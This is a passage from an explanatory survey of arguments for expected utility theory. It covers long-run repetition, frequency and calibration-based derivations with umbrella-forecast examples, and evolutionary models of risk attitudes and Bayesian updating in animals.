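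Wilkinson (2022), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, proves several theorems that partly support the long-run argument. For many risk-averse people, the option with the higher expected value becomes preferable if they repeat the choice often enough, or if enough other risky choices follow a choice they make only once. To show how many choices this can take, he gives the example of a $50 donation that can either cure one person of blindness for certain or buy a 1% chance of curing 101 people. The gamble has a slightly higher expected value, 1.01 cures against 1, but few donors will face this choice often enough to make the gamble preferable. If utility is the square root of the number of people cured, the safe donation remains better for up to 2,540 repetitions. If utility is the logarithm of that number plus one, it takes 5,060 repetitions for the gamble to become better.

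Someone with an exponential utility function who refuses a single bet will also refuse any number of repetitions of it, because past wins and losses never change her willingness to take a given bet. Zhao's theorem excludes such people, but they needn't be as risk-averse as his example. Someone with an exponential utility function can accept Samuelson's bet and still refuse any number of bets with stakes 100 times as large.

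Wilkinson lists further exceptions. If two options have the same expected value, a risk-averse person can prefer the safer one however often the choice comes up. If she rejects resolute choice, she may also become more cautious near the end of her life, when few decisions remain. The most important exception is that even a moderately risk-averse person will prefer the safe option if the stakes are high enough, however many ordinary decisions lie ahead of her. Wilkinson's examples include a political leader deciding whether to start a war.

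Zhao grants that his argument fails for people with few decisions left and for decisions that outweigh all the others, but thinks it applies to almost everyone almost all the time. Wilkinson replies that two theories can agree on nearly every choice and still differ on the ones that matter most. Both points seem right. Someone who makes small donations every month has a good reason to stop worrying about the risk in each one, but that reason doesn't extend to a leader deciding whether to go to war.

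### A choice that nothing else balances out

The long-run argument can apply even to a choice made only once. Someone who takes an unusual bet may take hundreds of other independent risks of a similar size during her life, and the argument applies to the total of them all. The argument fails for a true one-shot decision, whose stakes are too large for her other choices to balance out. Peirce's choice between eternal bliss and eternal misery is the extreme case, but choosing a career may also count.

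Carlsmith asks what someone should do if choosing between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,000 is the only choice she will ever make. He agrees with supporters of expected utility that she should take the gamble, but he doesn't think the long-run argument gives her any reason to. He also considers the reply that many people with the same values make similar choices, so the results average out across people instead of over time. This reply fails for someone whose goals nobody shares, such as a man who only wants to eat as many corn fritters as possible. It also fails when everyone's success depends on the same event. If there is a 5% chance that an asteroid is heading for Earth and a thousand people devote their careers to stopping it, there is still a 95% chance that none of them will achieve anything.

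Carlsmith prefers to defend expected utility with representation theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which don't depend on repetition. But these theorems start from the chooser's own preferences, so they don't provide the third-person justification that the long-run argument seemed to offer.

Even over a long series, the argument shows only that a good total is probable. Someone who takes Carlsmith's gamble 500 times has about a 1 in 150 chance of saving nobody, when she could have saved 500 people for certain. Taken together, the 500 rounds are a single case, so she needs the same kind of reason to prefer the gamble as Peirce's chooser does.

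## Can expected utility be rebuilt from frequencies?

The long-run argument takes expected utility as given and concerns whether maximising it is beneficial. Two writers have instead tried to derive the formula for expected utility from how often things happen.

### Preferences between endless sequences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern favoured a frequency reading of probability but didn't build it into their axioms. *Expected utility theory from the frequentist perspective* (Hu, 2013) does this by replacing their lotteries with infinite sequences of outcomes. The woman who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam would now have one holiday a year forever. Instead of a lottery that gives Cardiff a probability of 3/4, we would offer her a sequence in which Cardiff has a limiting frequency of 3/4. The sequence may be as regular as we like, because Hu's results hold with or without von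 Mises's second condition.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also need to mix lotteries, so Hu needs a way to mix sequences, and does it by shuffling two of them according to a list of 0s and 1s. At each 0 we take the next unused outcome from the first sequence, and at each 1 we take the next unused outcome from the second. If we shuffle "Cardiff every year" with "Amsterdam every year" and the list is 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, …, the result is three years in Cardiff, then one in Amsterdam, and so on. If the 0s have a limiting frequency of a, an outcome with frequency p in the first sequence and q in the second has frequency ap + (1 − a)q in the shuffle, which is how a compound lottery combines probabilities.

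The three axioms are then close copies of the originals:

- She can compare any two sequences, and her preferences are transitive.
- If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some shuffle of X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y.
- If she shuffles X and Y with the same third sequence, and each keeps the same share above zero, she prefers the shuffle containing X if and only if she prefers X to Y. The two lists of 0s and 1s need only have the same limiting frequencies, not the same order.

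Hu proves that the agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if outcomes can be assigned utilities such that she always prefers the sequence with the higher long-run average utility. This average is the sum of each outcome's utility times its limiting frequency, which is the expected utility formula with frequencies in place of probabilities. If living in Bangkok every year is as good to her as three years in Cardiff for every one in Amsterdam, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4, as it did with lotteries.

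The frequencies are facts about the sequences, but the utilities still come from the woman's preferences. So even if the construction succeeds, it gives a third-person account of only the probabilities.

### One draw in an endless sequence

The last axiom is more demanding than it looks, because it can require indifference to an outcome that recurs forever. Suppose the woman goes to Cardiff every year except years 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which she spends in hospital. The hospital years never stop, but their frequency approaches 0. We can describe this sequence as "Cardiff every year" shuffled with "hospital every year", using a list in which the 1s have frequency 0. The axiom lets us exchange that list for one with no 1s, so she must be indifferent between this life and one with no hospital years. Hu uses this kind of exchange as the first step of the proof.

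This indifference makes the theorem of little use to Peirce's chooser. Her preferences, if they fit the axioms, favour an endless series of draws from the pack with 25 red cards. But changing any one draw in that series from bliss to misery, or even a million draws, leaves the series exactly as good as before. She could adopt the principle that she should choose for one draw as she would for an endless series, but she would need a reason for it, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

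Oddly, the order of outcomes also matters. If she likes heads better than tails, she must prefer HTHTHT… to a rearrangement that lowers the limiting frequency of heads to 1/3, although every toss has the same result in both.

Hu gives another version for finite sequences, which avoids limits. It needs the extra axiom that the agent is indifferent between a sequence and the same sequence repeated any number of times. A single draw now counts, because it is a sequence of length one. But a sequence lists what happens, so her draw is either "bliss" or "misery", and a 25-to-1 mixture needs a sequence of at least 26 draws. The extra axiom also makes her care about averages rather than totals. Saving two lives in one round is then better than saving one life in each of a thousand rounds, a ranking few donors would accept.

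*Calibration, Expected Utility and Local Optimality* proposes a framework in which people maximise expected utility on each trial, using probabilities that match long-run frequencies, so the trials still have to repeat.

### Adding up what actually happens

Höltgen starts with a finite list of events and a number for each, which he calls its prediction. The number could come from a computer model, a mortality table or a guess. He doesn't use infinite sequences or preferences between them.

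Let pᵢ be the prediction for event i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Someone receives utility aᵢ if it occurs and bᵢ if it doesn't. The utility she actually receives from the whole list is the sum of

yᵢ × aᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) × bᵢ

Now suppose the predictions are calibrated on sets of equal utility. This means that if we group the events by their value of a, the predictions in each group add up to the number of events in it that occur. The same must be true if we group them by their value of b.

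The proof takes three steps:

1. Consider all the events for which a is, say, 5. Together they contribute 5 times the number of them that occur. By calibration, that number is the sum of their predictions, so we can replace each yᵢ with pᵢ without changing the contribution. We do this for every value of a.
2. Consider all the events for which b is, say, 2. They contribute 2 times the number that don't occur, which is the size of the group minus the sum of its predictions. So we can replace each 1 − yᵢ with 1 − pᵢ, and we do this for every value of b.
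3. The total is now the sum of pᵢ × aᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) × bᵢ, which is the sum of the expected utilities.

The utility she receives therefore equals her total expected utility. This follows from arithmetic, without assuming that the events have true probabilities, and it would hold even if everything that happens were fixed in advance. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) describes a similar "no surprises" guarantee, but there the loss people expect equals the average loss over a probability distribution, so that version is defined using probabilities from the start.

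Exact calibration is unrealistic, but Höltgen shows that small errors in the groups produce only small errors in the total. We can also group events whose utilities are close but not equal. If the utilities in a group differ by at most 0.1, grouping them shifts the total by at most 0.1 per event.

Calibration also gives a reason to obey the probability axioms, without any appeal to bets. The woman in the earlier example had credence 0.2 that the first rain would fall before noon, 0.2 that it would fall after noon, and 0.3 that it would rain at all. If she makes the same three predictions on each of 100 days, the first two are calibrated only if the first rain falls before noon on 20 days and after noon on 20 others, which makes 40 rainy days. The third is calibrated only if it rains on 30. At least one of her three sets of predictions must therefore be miscalibrated, whatever the weather.

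### When to carry an umbrella

Höltgen applies the result to someone who sees a rain forecast every morning. She loses 1 unit of utility if she carries an umbrella on a dry day and 3 units if she goes without one on a wet day. She loses nothing otherwise. If the forecast probability of rain is p, her expected loss is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it. She therefore does better to carry it when 1 − p is less than 3p, or when p is above 25%.

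Suppose, to put numbers on this, that the forecast is 10% on 60 days and 50% on another 40, and that it rains on exactly 6 of the first group and 20 of the second. Her actual costs depend on her policy:

| Policy | Days costing 3 | Days costing 1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry when the forecast is 50% | 6 | 20 | 38 |
| Always carry | 0 | 74 | 74 |
| Never carry | 26 | 0 | 78 |
| Carry when the forecast is 10% | 20 | 54 | 114 |

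Each total is also the sum of the expected costs she could have calculated from the forecasts. For the best policy, that sum is 60 × 0.3 + 40 × 0.5 = 38.

From the forecasts, she can work out both the totals and how many days of each kind to expect, and she could use the latter to follow some other rule. Someone who mainly wants never to get soaked should always carry the umbrella, although she loses 74 by doing so. Höltgen's result therefore supports maximising expected utility only for people who want the largest total.

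How accurate the forecasts must be also depends on which policies she compares. If her policy depends only on whether the forecast is above some threshold, the forecasts only need to be calibrated among days with the same forecast, which people commonly expect of meteorologists. But over 100 days there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible policies for carrying an umbrella. The best is to carry it on exactly the wet days, and another is to carry it only on day 37. To predict how well that second policy would do, the forecast for day 37 would have to be calibrated on its own, which means it must be 0% or 100% and correct. Höltgen points out that comparing every possible policy would therefore require perfect prediction.

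The condition also becomes stricter if the losses vary. If umbrellas are useless in high wind, the forecasts have to be calibrated separately on windy days. In the example, all 20 wet days among the 40 with a 50% forecast could have been windy, and the forecast would still have been calibrated for the 40 days as a group.

A person doesn't need calibration on sets that make no difference to her. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) considers a person who knows only that her forecasts pass certain calibration tests, and who prepares for the worst case compatible with those tests. If one of these tests is tailored to her decision, her best policy is to treat the forecasts as correct.

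### Why expect calibration?

So far, we know only that the totals match if the predictions are calibrated. Whether they are calibrated depends on events that haven't happened yet when she decides.

Höltgen gives an argument from counting, similar to one that the philosopher Donald Williams made in 1947. Imagine a large collection of predictions, past and future, that are on average 20 percentage points too high. We have checked only 200 of them. Some sets of 200 would mislead us by showing an average error below 5 points, and we want to know how common these sets are. A standard inequality says that among all possible samples of size d, the share whose average error falls short of the collection's by at least ε is no more than

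exp(−dε²/2)

Here d is 200 and ε is 0.15, so the share is at most exp(−2.25), or about 10.5%. Höltgen gives "less than 10%", which is slightly too low. With samples of 500, the share is at most 0.4%.

The inequality counts possible samples, so it needs no probabilities either. But it gives us a reason to trust a forecaster only if we assume that her record isn't one of the misleading samples. Peirce's chooser similarly had to assume that her card wouldn't be the black one. Even a representative record contains only past predictions, and the climate or the forecaster's methods may change. Höltgen accepts that the argument works only where we can reasonably treat past and future cases as one population, and he doesn't claim that it proves induction is reliable.

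Another line of research tries to guarantee calibration whatever happens. The easiest goal is to keep the sum of the forecasts close to the total number of wet days. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes a method that amounts to forecasting 0% on the first day, then 100% after each wet day and 0% after each dry one. The sum of the forecasts then equals the number of wet days through yesterday, so it is always within one of the number through today. This holds for any weather, and the forecaster needs no knowledge of meteorology.

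Calibration among days with the same forecast is harder to guarantee. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) illustrates the problem using an opponent who sees each forecast and then decides whether the event happens. He makes it happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so every forecast differs from the outcome by at least 50 percentage points.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, who picks the events. There is always some series of events on which the forecaster does badly if she can't randomise, but if she can, she can bring her forecasts as close as she likes to the actual frequencies. For example, she might toss a coin to decide between announcing 30% and 40%, and Nature has to choose the weather without knowing how the coin landed. Foster and Hart (2021), in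 *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, trace all such results to the idea of choosing each forecast so that the expected track record can only improve.

Foster and Vohra's method reduces calibration error slowly. According to Qiao and Zhao's *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025), it keeps the total error after T forecasts to roughly T^(2/3), so the error per forecast shrinks like 1/T^(1/3). Cutting the error per forecast to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many forecasts. Later researchers have lowered the 2/3 exponent slightly, but have also shown that no method can get it below about 0.544.

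These methods can't define probability, because the forecaster's coin must have known probabilities and the guarantee holds only with high probability over its tosses. But they show that a forecaster can be well calibrated without insight into the weather.

### What calibration is worth

Perdomo and Recht conclude that the benefit of calibration is that it helps forecasters communicate. When a calibrated forecaster announces 70%, listeners know that such events have happened 70% of the time. Beyond this shared interpretation, they write, "calibration doesn't mean much". In their example, a constant forecast of 1/2 for a string of random bits, half of them 1s, is calibrated but as unhelpful as the Dutch forecaster's daily 50%.

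Höltgen disagrees, arguing that even a forecast that only matches the overall frequency lets people choose the action that suits the more common outcome. If two forecasters are equally good at telling wet days from dry ones but only one is calibrated, people who act on that one's forecasts will do better. Calibrated forecasts also let people compare policies by the results each will produce.

To see what each side has right, we can use an example from Foster and Hart (2023), in which wet and dry days alternate. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who announces a 50% chance of rain every day. Both are calibrated. We can add a third forecaster who predicts yesterday's weather for today, and let the woman with the umbrella act on each forecaster's predictions for 100 days.

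The repeating forecaster is wrong every day. The woman carries her umbrella on all 50 dry days and leaves it at home on all 50 wet ones, so her total loss is 50 × 1 + 50 × 3 = 200, while her expected loss was 0. The forecasts sum to 50, which is exactly the number of wet days, but Höltgen's condition fails because none of the days on which she carried the umbrella was wet.

In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) divide such losses into two parts. The part due to miscalibration equals her regret, which is how much less she would have lost if she had chosen the best action in hindsight for each forecast. The other part is due to poor refinement, meaning that the forecaster gives the same forecast on days that turn out differently.

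| Forecaster | Total cost | Due to miscalibration | Due to poor refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats yesterday's weather | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Always 50% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So acting on miscalibrated forecasts can lead to large losses, which supports Höltgen. Foster and Hart also prove that forecasts calibrated in the ordinary sense eventually leave no such regret for anyone who acts on them, whatever her utilities, provided they are bounded. But the repeating forecaster separates wet days from dry ones perfectly and only labels them the wrong way round. A woman who checked his record would soon learn to carry her umbrella when he announced 0%. His failure is one of communication, as Perdomo and Recht would expect. The forecaster who always announces 50% doesn't have this failing, and studying his record wouldn't help her reduce the remaining loss.

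*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) evaluates weather forecasts by the decisions people base on them. Its criteria are that the expected cost should be close to the observed cost and that the observed cost should be low. Calibration helps with the first, but the second also requires some knowledge of the weather. Höltgen himself says that methods that only correct past errors often predict little more than the overall frequency.

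### A few grave decisions

The umbrella example has 100 decisions with the same stakes. A patient choosing a treatment for breast cancer may never face comparable stakes again, and Höltgen concedes that calibration on such a small set is too much to hope for. He suggests that a method's good record still gives some reason, perhaps weak, to expect a small error on a single prediction. He also thinks risk aversion may be more sensible in such cases than in a long series of small decisions.

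A good record can even conflict with the interests of the person deciding. Qiao and Zhao point out that most measures of calibration give a forecaster who knows the future an incentive to misreport it. Suppose she has announced 50% ten times, the event has occurred only four times, and she is now certain that it will occur in the eleventh case. If she truthfully announces 100%, her forecasts of 50% remain one event too high in total. If she announces 50% again, the gap shrinks to half an event. This improves her record, but the person acting on the eleventh forecast would have been much better off knowing that the event was certain.

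## Why would natural selection favour expected utility?

The long-run argument needs many decisions by one person, so it does not apply to Peirce's chooser, who makes only one. Natural selection acts on populations, and a population may contain thousands of animals that each gamble only once.

Suppose the animals of some species reproduce once, without sex, and then die, and their offspring inherit their way of choosing. Cautious animals always leave 2.2 offspring each. Bold animals leave either 4 or 1, with equal chance. The bold animals face independent risk, meaning that one animal's luck has no effect on another's.

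About half the bold animals do worse than every cautious one. But the other half leave 4 offspring, so in a large population the bold type multiplies by about 2.5 each generation. After ten generations, the bold type has grown to about 9,500 times its original number (2.5¹⁰), and the cautious type to about 2,700 times (2.2¹⁰). If the two types started equally common, 78% of the population is now bold.

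The law of large numbers makes this growth predictable, as in the long-run argument, but here it averages over individuals rather than over one individual's choices. Among 10,000 bold animals, the average number of offspring will usually be between 2.47 and 2.53. Among ten, there is a 17% chance of an average below 2.2. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, gives an approximate formula by the biologist John Gillespie for the effect of population size. Under independent risk, a type's fitness (its long-run reproductive success) is its expected number of offspring minus the variance of that number divided by the population size. The variance for bold animals is 2.25, so the reduction is about 0.0002 in a population of 10,000. In a population of five it is 0.45, which makes the bold type less fit than the cautious one.

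The bold type needs only a large finite population to spread, and its members need not care about Peirce's endless community. A bold animal that leaves only one offspring gains nothing from the success of other bold animals. Whether their success could give an individual a reason to gamble is a separate question.

### From offspring to utility

Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, proved that in a fixed environment the type with the highest expected number of offspring takes over. A fixed environment has no events, such as harsh winters, that affect the whole population at once. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, explains that the proof allows a population to start small, and so it may die out through bad luck. For example, if a population starts with one animal, and every animal leaves 5 offspring or none with equal chance,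 it has about a 52% chance of dying out, even though the expected number of offspring is 2.5. The result applies to populations that survive.

Animals mostly gamble with food and safety, and only indirectly with offspring. Let f(x) be the expected number of offspring of an animal that obtains x units of food. If a gamble gives x₁ units with probability P(x₁), x₂ units with probability P(x₂), and so on, its expected number of offspring is

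P(x₁) × f(x₁) + P(x₂) × f(x₂) + …

This is the formula for expected utility, with f as the utility function. The type that takes over will therefore choose among gambles for food as if it maximised expected utility.

Both parts of the formula are now third-personal, whereas in Hu's theorem only the probabilities were. An observer could estimate f by giving animals different amounts of food and counting their offspring. She could estimate the probabilities by counting how often each result occurs among animals that take the gamble.

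The shape of f determines how the animals should treat risk. Okasha describes an animal that can forage in a safe place, where it always finds 5 units of food, or in a risky one, where it finds 9 units half the time and only 1 the other half, when a predator interrupts it but never kills it. Both places provide 5 units on average, so if offspring are proportional to food, neither is better. But each extra unit of food usually adds fewer offspring than the last. Suppose the expected number of offspring is the square root of the amount of food. The safe place then yields √5, or about 2.24, and the risky place yields (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The risky place is only as good as a guaranteed 4 units, so animals that choose the safe place will take over the population.

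These animals are risk-averse about food although they are risk-neutral about offspring. The curve can also bend the other way. If an animal needs 8 units of food to survive the winter, it will certainly die in the safe place but has an even chance of surviving in the risky one, so it should gamble.

An animal that can tell which situation it is in will do better than one that always plays safe or always gambles. Robson and Robalino (2025) use this point in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* to argue that selection need not give every individual the same attitude to risk. They compare this flexibility with that of North American red squirrels, whose first births came an average of 18 days earlier when spruce cones became more abundant.

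### Savage's axioms

In 1987 William Cooper offered an evolutionary explanation of why anyone's choices would satisfy Savage's axioms. He assumed that types compete by their expected number of offspring, and checked the axioms in detail under that assumption. Cooper (2001) states the result as a theorem in *The Evolutionary Derivation of Inductive Logic (Part I)*: organisms with evolutionarily stable strategies, which rivals can't displace, conform to Savage's axioms. Savage's own theorem then supplies their probabilities and utilities.

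Axioms of this kind should hold because expected numbers of offspring are ordinary numbers, so any two can be compared and the ranking can't be circular. If option A yields 3 offspring on average and B yields 2, a half-and-half mix of A with some third option also yields more on average than the same mix with B. Robson remarks that Cooper's conclusion essentially follows from the law of large numbers. Cooper's model includes shared risks, but it assumes that one type has the most expected offspring in every environment, so those risks can't change which type selection favours.

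Animals don't always conform to expected utility theory. Okasha cites experiments by Kagel, Battalio and Green in which rats violated the independence axiom in broadly the same ways as people do. So we can't infer from the theorem alone how a particular species will choose. The experiments don't refute the theorem, though, because the rats' ancestors may have faced other kinds of risk, or a habit that works well in the wild may work badly in a laboratory.

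### What to do about a rustle

Animals often get some information before they act. Suppose a predator is nearby on 10% of occasions. The grass rustles on 80% of occasions when a predator is nearby and on 20% of occasions when none is. Fleeing reduces the animal's expected offspring by 1 unit, because it loses feeding time. If it stays when a predator is nearby, the predator catches it, which reduces its expected offspring by 10 units.

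A policy tells the animal what to do after each signal. With two signals and two actions, there are four policies. Over 1,000 typical occasions, they have these results:

| Policy | Flights | Captures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flee at a rustle, otherwise stay | 260 | 20 | 460 |
| Always flee | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Never flee | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Stay at a rustle, otherwise flee | 740 | 80 | 1,540 |

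We can find the best policy without listing them all. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a predator after a rustle:

P(predator | rustle) = (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 31%

After silence, the probability of a predator is 0.02 ÷ 0.74, or about 3%. Staying has an expected loss of 10 times the probability of a predator, and fleeing always loses 1, so the animal should flee when that probability is above 10%. It should therefore flee at a rustle and otherwise stay.

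*The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, also by Okasha, generalises this to any finite number of states, signals and actions. A policy's expected number of offspring is a sum with one term for each signal: the signal's probability multiplied by the expected number of offspring given that signal and the policy's action in response. The action chosen for one signal doesn't restrict the choice for another, so we can maximise each term separately. A policy is therefore the fittest, or tied for fittest, if and only if it picks a best action for every signal that sometimes occurs, which means acting as if it updated by Bayes' rule and then maximised expected offspring.

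Merely paying attention to the signal isn't enough. In Okasha's own example, an animal faces no predator half the time, a snake a third of the time and a leopard a sixth of the time. An alarm tells it that there is a predator but not which kind. These are its offspring for each action:

| Action | No predator | Snake | Leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb a tree | 5 | 4 | 0 |
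| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 |

An animal that ignores the alarm and always stays has 5 expected offspring. One that prepares for the worst flees at the alarm, because fleeing guarantees at least 1 offspring. This strategy gives it 5.67 expected offspring. A Bayesian animal climbs at the alarm, because a snake is then twice as likely as a leopard, and has 6.33 expected offspring.

Philosophers already had a similar argument for Bayes' rule. Peter Brown and Patrick Maher showed that if someone will maximise expected utility after receiving evidence, she should plan to update by Bayes' rule, judged by her present credences. In Okasha's version, the starting probabilities are the frequencies of predators and rustles in the environment, and the payoffs are offspring. His proof also covers animals that have no beliefs and don't maximise anything, and shows that none of them can do better than an animal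 that updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility.

The animal doesn't need to know these probabilities. The rule "run at a rustle" is enough, and an observer could still describe the animal as a Bayesian. But this description omits an important difference between animals. If predators became rarer and were nearby only 2% of the time, a rustle would mean a predator in about 7.5% of cases, and the animal should stay. An animal that tracked how common predators were could adjust, while one with the fixed rule would keep running. Okasha doesn't try to determine when selection will produce each kind.

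He also acknowledges that the best policy won't necessarily evolve, and that people are notoriously bad at estimating conditional probabilities. Some animals do well at simpler tasks. Robson describes an experiment in which great tits had to choose between two food sources with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food early on to find out which was better, and came within 5% of the theoretical maximum payoff.

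Okasha's proof requires independent risk and a large population, so it may not apply to signals of bad weather, which affects many animals at once. In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Updating Risk and Ambiguity Preferences*, Sadowski and Sarver (2026) use a model that generalises Robson's. They find that the evolutionarily best way of updating keeps an agent's choices consistent with its earlier plans but systematically violates consequentialism, the rule that only outcomes that are still possible should affect a choice.

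### Why animals want food and sex

People clearly want things other than offspring for their own sake, although if selection maximises expected offspring, we might expect animals to want offspring and to value everything else only as a means to them. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, point to the "demographic transition", in which people had fewer children even as incomes rose.

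One explanation is that an individual has too few offspring to learn from, while an inherited taste in effect reflects the experience of a great many ancestors. In an example by Robson and Robalino, option A gives 2 offspring with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, while option B has these probabilities reversed. An animal that cares only about offspring tries each option once, then sticks with whichever did better, choosing at random if they tie. It settles on B a third of the time. Its expected number of offspring after the trial is about 1.56, compared with 1.67 for an animal born with a taste for A. After ten generations at these rates, the type born with the taste will have grown about twice as much as the other.

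*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) gives a different explanation, which depends on mistakes in interpreting evidence. In its model, an animal decides whether to accept an option, such as a chance to eat, and then either survives to reproduce or doesn't. Survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. Eating may also have a utility of its own, y. The animal gets an impression of its chance of survival if it eats and another if it doesn't, turns them into estimates, and maximises expected utility.

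If the animal interprets its impressions correctly, the best value of y is 0. It will then eat exactly when it thinks eating will help it survive. But if it misjudges the evidence, some other value of y will almost always be better.

In one of their examples, the chance of survival after eating is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal perceives it perfectly. The chance of survival without eating is always 1/3, but the animal's impression of it is pure noise, also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal treats that impression as accurate. Since the noise averages 1/2, the animal tends to be too optimistic about going hungry. Samuelson and Swinkels calculate that the best value of y is 1/3, so the animal should enjoy eating a third as much as it values survival. This raises its overall chance of survival from 50% to about 52.5%. With perfect information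 about both options, the chance would be about 55.6%.

Better beliefs would therefore help more than a taste for food, but they are much harder to evolve. A mutation can easily make an animal like some food a little more. It would take a great many mutations to produce an animal born understanding nutrition or, in another of their examples, knowing that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a successful birth.

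The strength of these desires needn't match the average value of what is desired. A slight increase in an animal's liking for steak changes its behaviour only when it was almost undecided about eating one. The best strength for the desire therefore depends on the mistakes the animal makes in those close cases. If the animal already understands that eating a certain food will help it survive, it needs no extra liking for that food, however valuable it is.

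An animal may also make different mistakes in different situations. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that our ancestors could judge fairly well whether a particular hunt was too dangerous, but not whether it was safe to skip a meal, because a famine can follow many good years. They would then have benefited from wanting a steak in front of them more than one they still had to hunt. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why someone may prefer to have the cashews put away before dinner, although she will eat them if they stay on the table. For her, sitting in front of them without eating is worse than either eating them or having them put away.

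This complicates the link between selection and decision theory. In the standard theory, a person gets the same utility from an outcome regardless of what else was available. Samuelson and Swinkels's agents still maximise expected utility given their estimates, but they get less utility from going without cashews when the bowl is in sight. An observer who saw only what they ate could easily conclude that their preferences were inconsistent.

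In Rayo and Robson's model, inherited desires and individual knowledge can together produce the best possible choice. For example, evolution has established that food is good for survival, while the individual knows where to find it today. Under certain conditions, a desire for offspring combined with a suitable liking for each action is enough for this. Vromen objects in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* that Robson's evolutionary stories about utility ignore several relevant ideas from other evolutionary research, and that taking these ideas seriously leads to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

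### Selection across many games

Most of these models cover one kind of choice at a time. But animals use the same brain for many problems, including some where the result depends on what another animal does. Galeazzi and Franke, in *Smart Representations*, therefore simulated competition between general ways of choosing across 100,000 randomly generated games. Each game had two players with the same options, and the payoffs were in units of fitness.

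Their agents differed in how they valued results and in how precise their beliefs were. Some valued each result by its actual fitness, and others by regret, meaning how far it fell short of the best they could have done against the opponent's move. Some had precise beliefs and treated all the opponent's moves as equally likely, while the rest had completely imprecise beliefs and considered every assignment of probabilities possible. All the agents chose the action whose expected value was highest under the least favourable probabilities they considered possible. For agents with precise beliefs, this cautious rule is the same as maximising expected utility, because they consider only one assignment of probabilities.

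A simple game shows how regret can help. Two players each choose left or right. If both choose left, each gets 1, and if both choose right, each gets 2. Otherwise they get nothing. An agent with imprecise beliefs that looks at fitness has no preference, because either choice could yield 0. An agent that looks at regret chooses right, because choosing left could leave it 2 worse off than the other choice would have, while choosing right could leave it only 1 worse off.

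The researchers also simulated decisions without an opponent, in which the agent was uncertain about the state of the world. The table gives average fitness, and in the two columns for games the opponent has precise beliefs and values fitness:

| Agent | Games with 2 actions | Games with 2 to 10 actions | Solitary decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness, precise beliefs | 6.66 | 6.93 | 6.66 |
| Regret, precise beliefs | 6.66 | 6.93 | 6.66 |
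| Regret, imprecise beliefs | 6.66 | 6.56 | 6.32 |
| Fitness, imprecise beliefs | 6.49 | 6.48 | 6.24 |

When beliefs are precise, agents who value fitness and agents who value regret make the same choices. This is because regret subtracts from each payoff the best payoff available against the opponent's move, and the expected size of this deduction is the same whatever the agent does. When beliefs are imprecise, agents who value regret do better in all three settings.

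An agent may therefore do better if its utilities don't match fitness. Galeazzi and Franke also considered a population whose beliefs are precise 98% of the time and imprecise the rest. In their simulations of the larger games, the agents whose utilities were based on regret always took over, although their average payoff was only about 0.002 higher. Galeazzi and Franke claim only that such utilities can beat ones that match fitness, not that they are the best possible.

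These results are only a limited challenge to expected utility. In the larger games and the solitary decisions, the agents who do best have precise beliefs and maximise expected utility. In the solitary decisions, their beliefs also match the actual frequencies, because the simulation picks each state equally often. Regret has an advantage only among agents who can't, or don't, settle on one set of probabilities. The simulations suggest that selection would often remove imprecise beliefs if it could also change how agents form beliefs, but Galeazzi and Franke leave the evolution of beliefs for later work.

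## What if a whole population shares the same risk?

Bold animals, which leave either 4 offspring or 1, spread in the earlier example because each animal's outcome was independent of the others'. Now suppose the weather determines the outcome for all of them. In good years every bold animal leaves 4 offspring, and in bad years every bold animal leaves 1. Good and bad years are equally likely, and one year's weather has no effect on the next. This risk is shared because it affects the whole population at once.

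Each bold animal has the same prospects as before, with 2.5 expected offspring. But all bold animals now share the same good or bad year, so their results no longer average out within a generation. Over ten typical generations, five good years and five bad ones multiply the bold type by 4⁵ × 1⁵ = 1,024, while the cautious type, with 2.2 offspring each, multiplies by about 2,700.

Growing 1,024-fold in ten generations is the same as doubling in each. The factor of 2 is the geometric mean of 4 and 1, which is the constant growth factor that would give the same total growth. For two equally likely factors, the geometric mean is the square root of their product.

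The *expected* size of the bold population is still larger, and is the same as under independent risk. But most of this expectation comes from unusually lucky histories, as with the investment that doubles or halves each year. If the two types start equally common, the bold type has a 38% chance of being ahead after ten generations, 10% after 100, and less than 1 in 100,000 after 1,000.

Okasha gives a second approximate formula by Gillespie for risks that a whole population shares. It subtracts half the variance from the expected number of offspring, whatever the size of the population, so a large population does not protect the bold type. The formula is accurate only for small variations around a growth factor of 1. For the bold type it gives about 1.4 instead of the correct value of 2.

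### Averaging within years and between years

Most real risks lie between the two extremes. A harsh winter threatens every animal in a region, while a predator usually catches one animal and leaves its neighbour alone. Robson gives a criterion that covers any mixture of shared and independent risk:

1. For each environment, such as a good or a bad year, work out the average number of offspring that members of the type would have.
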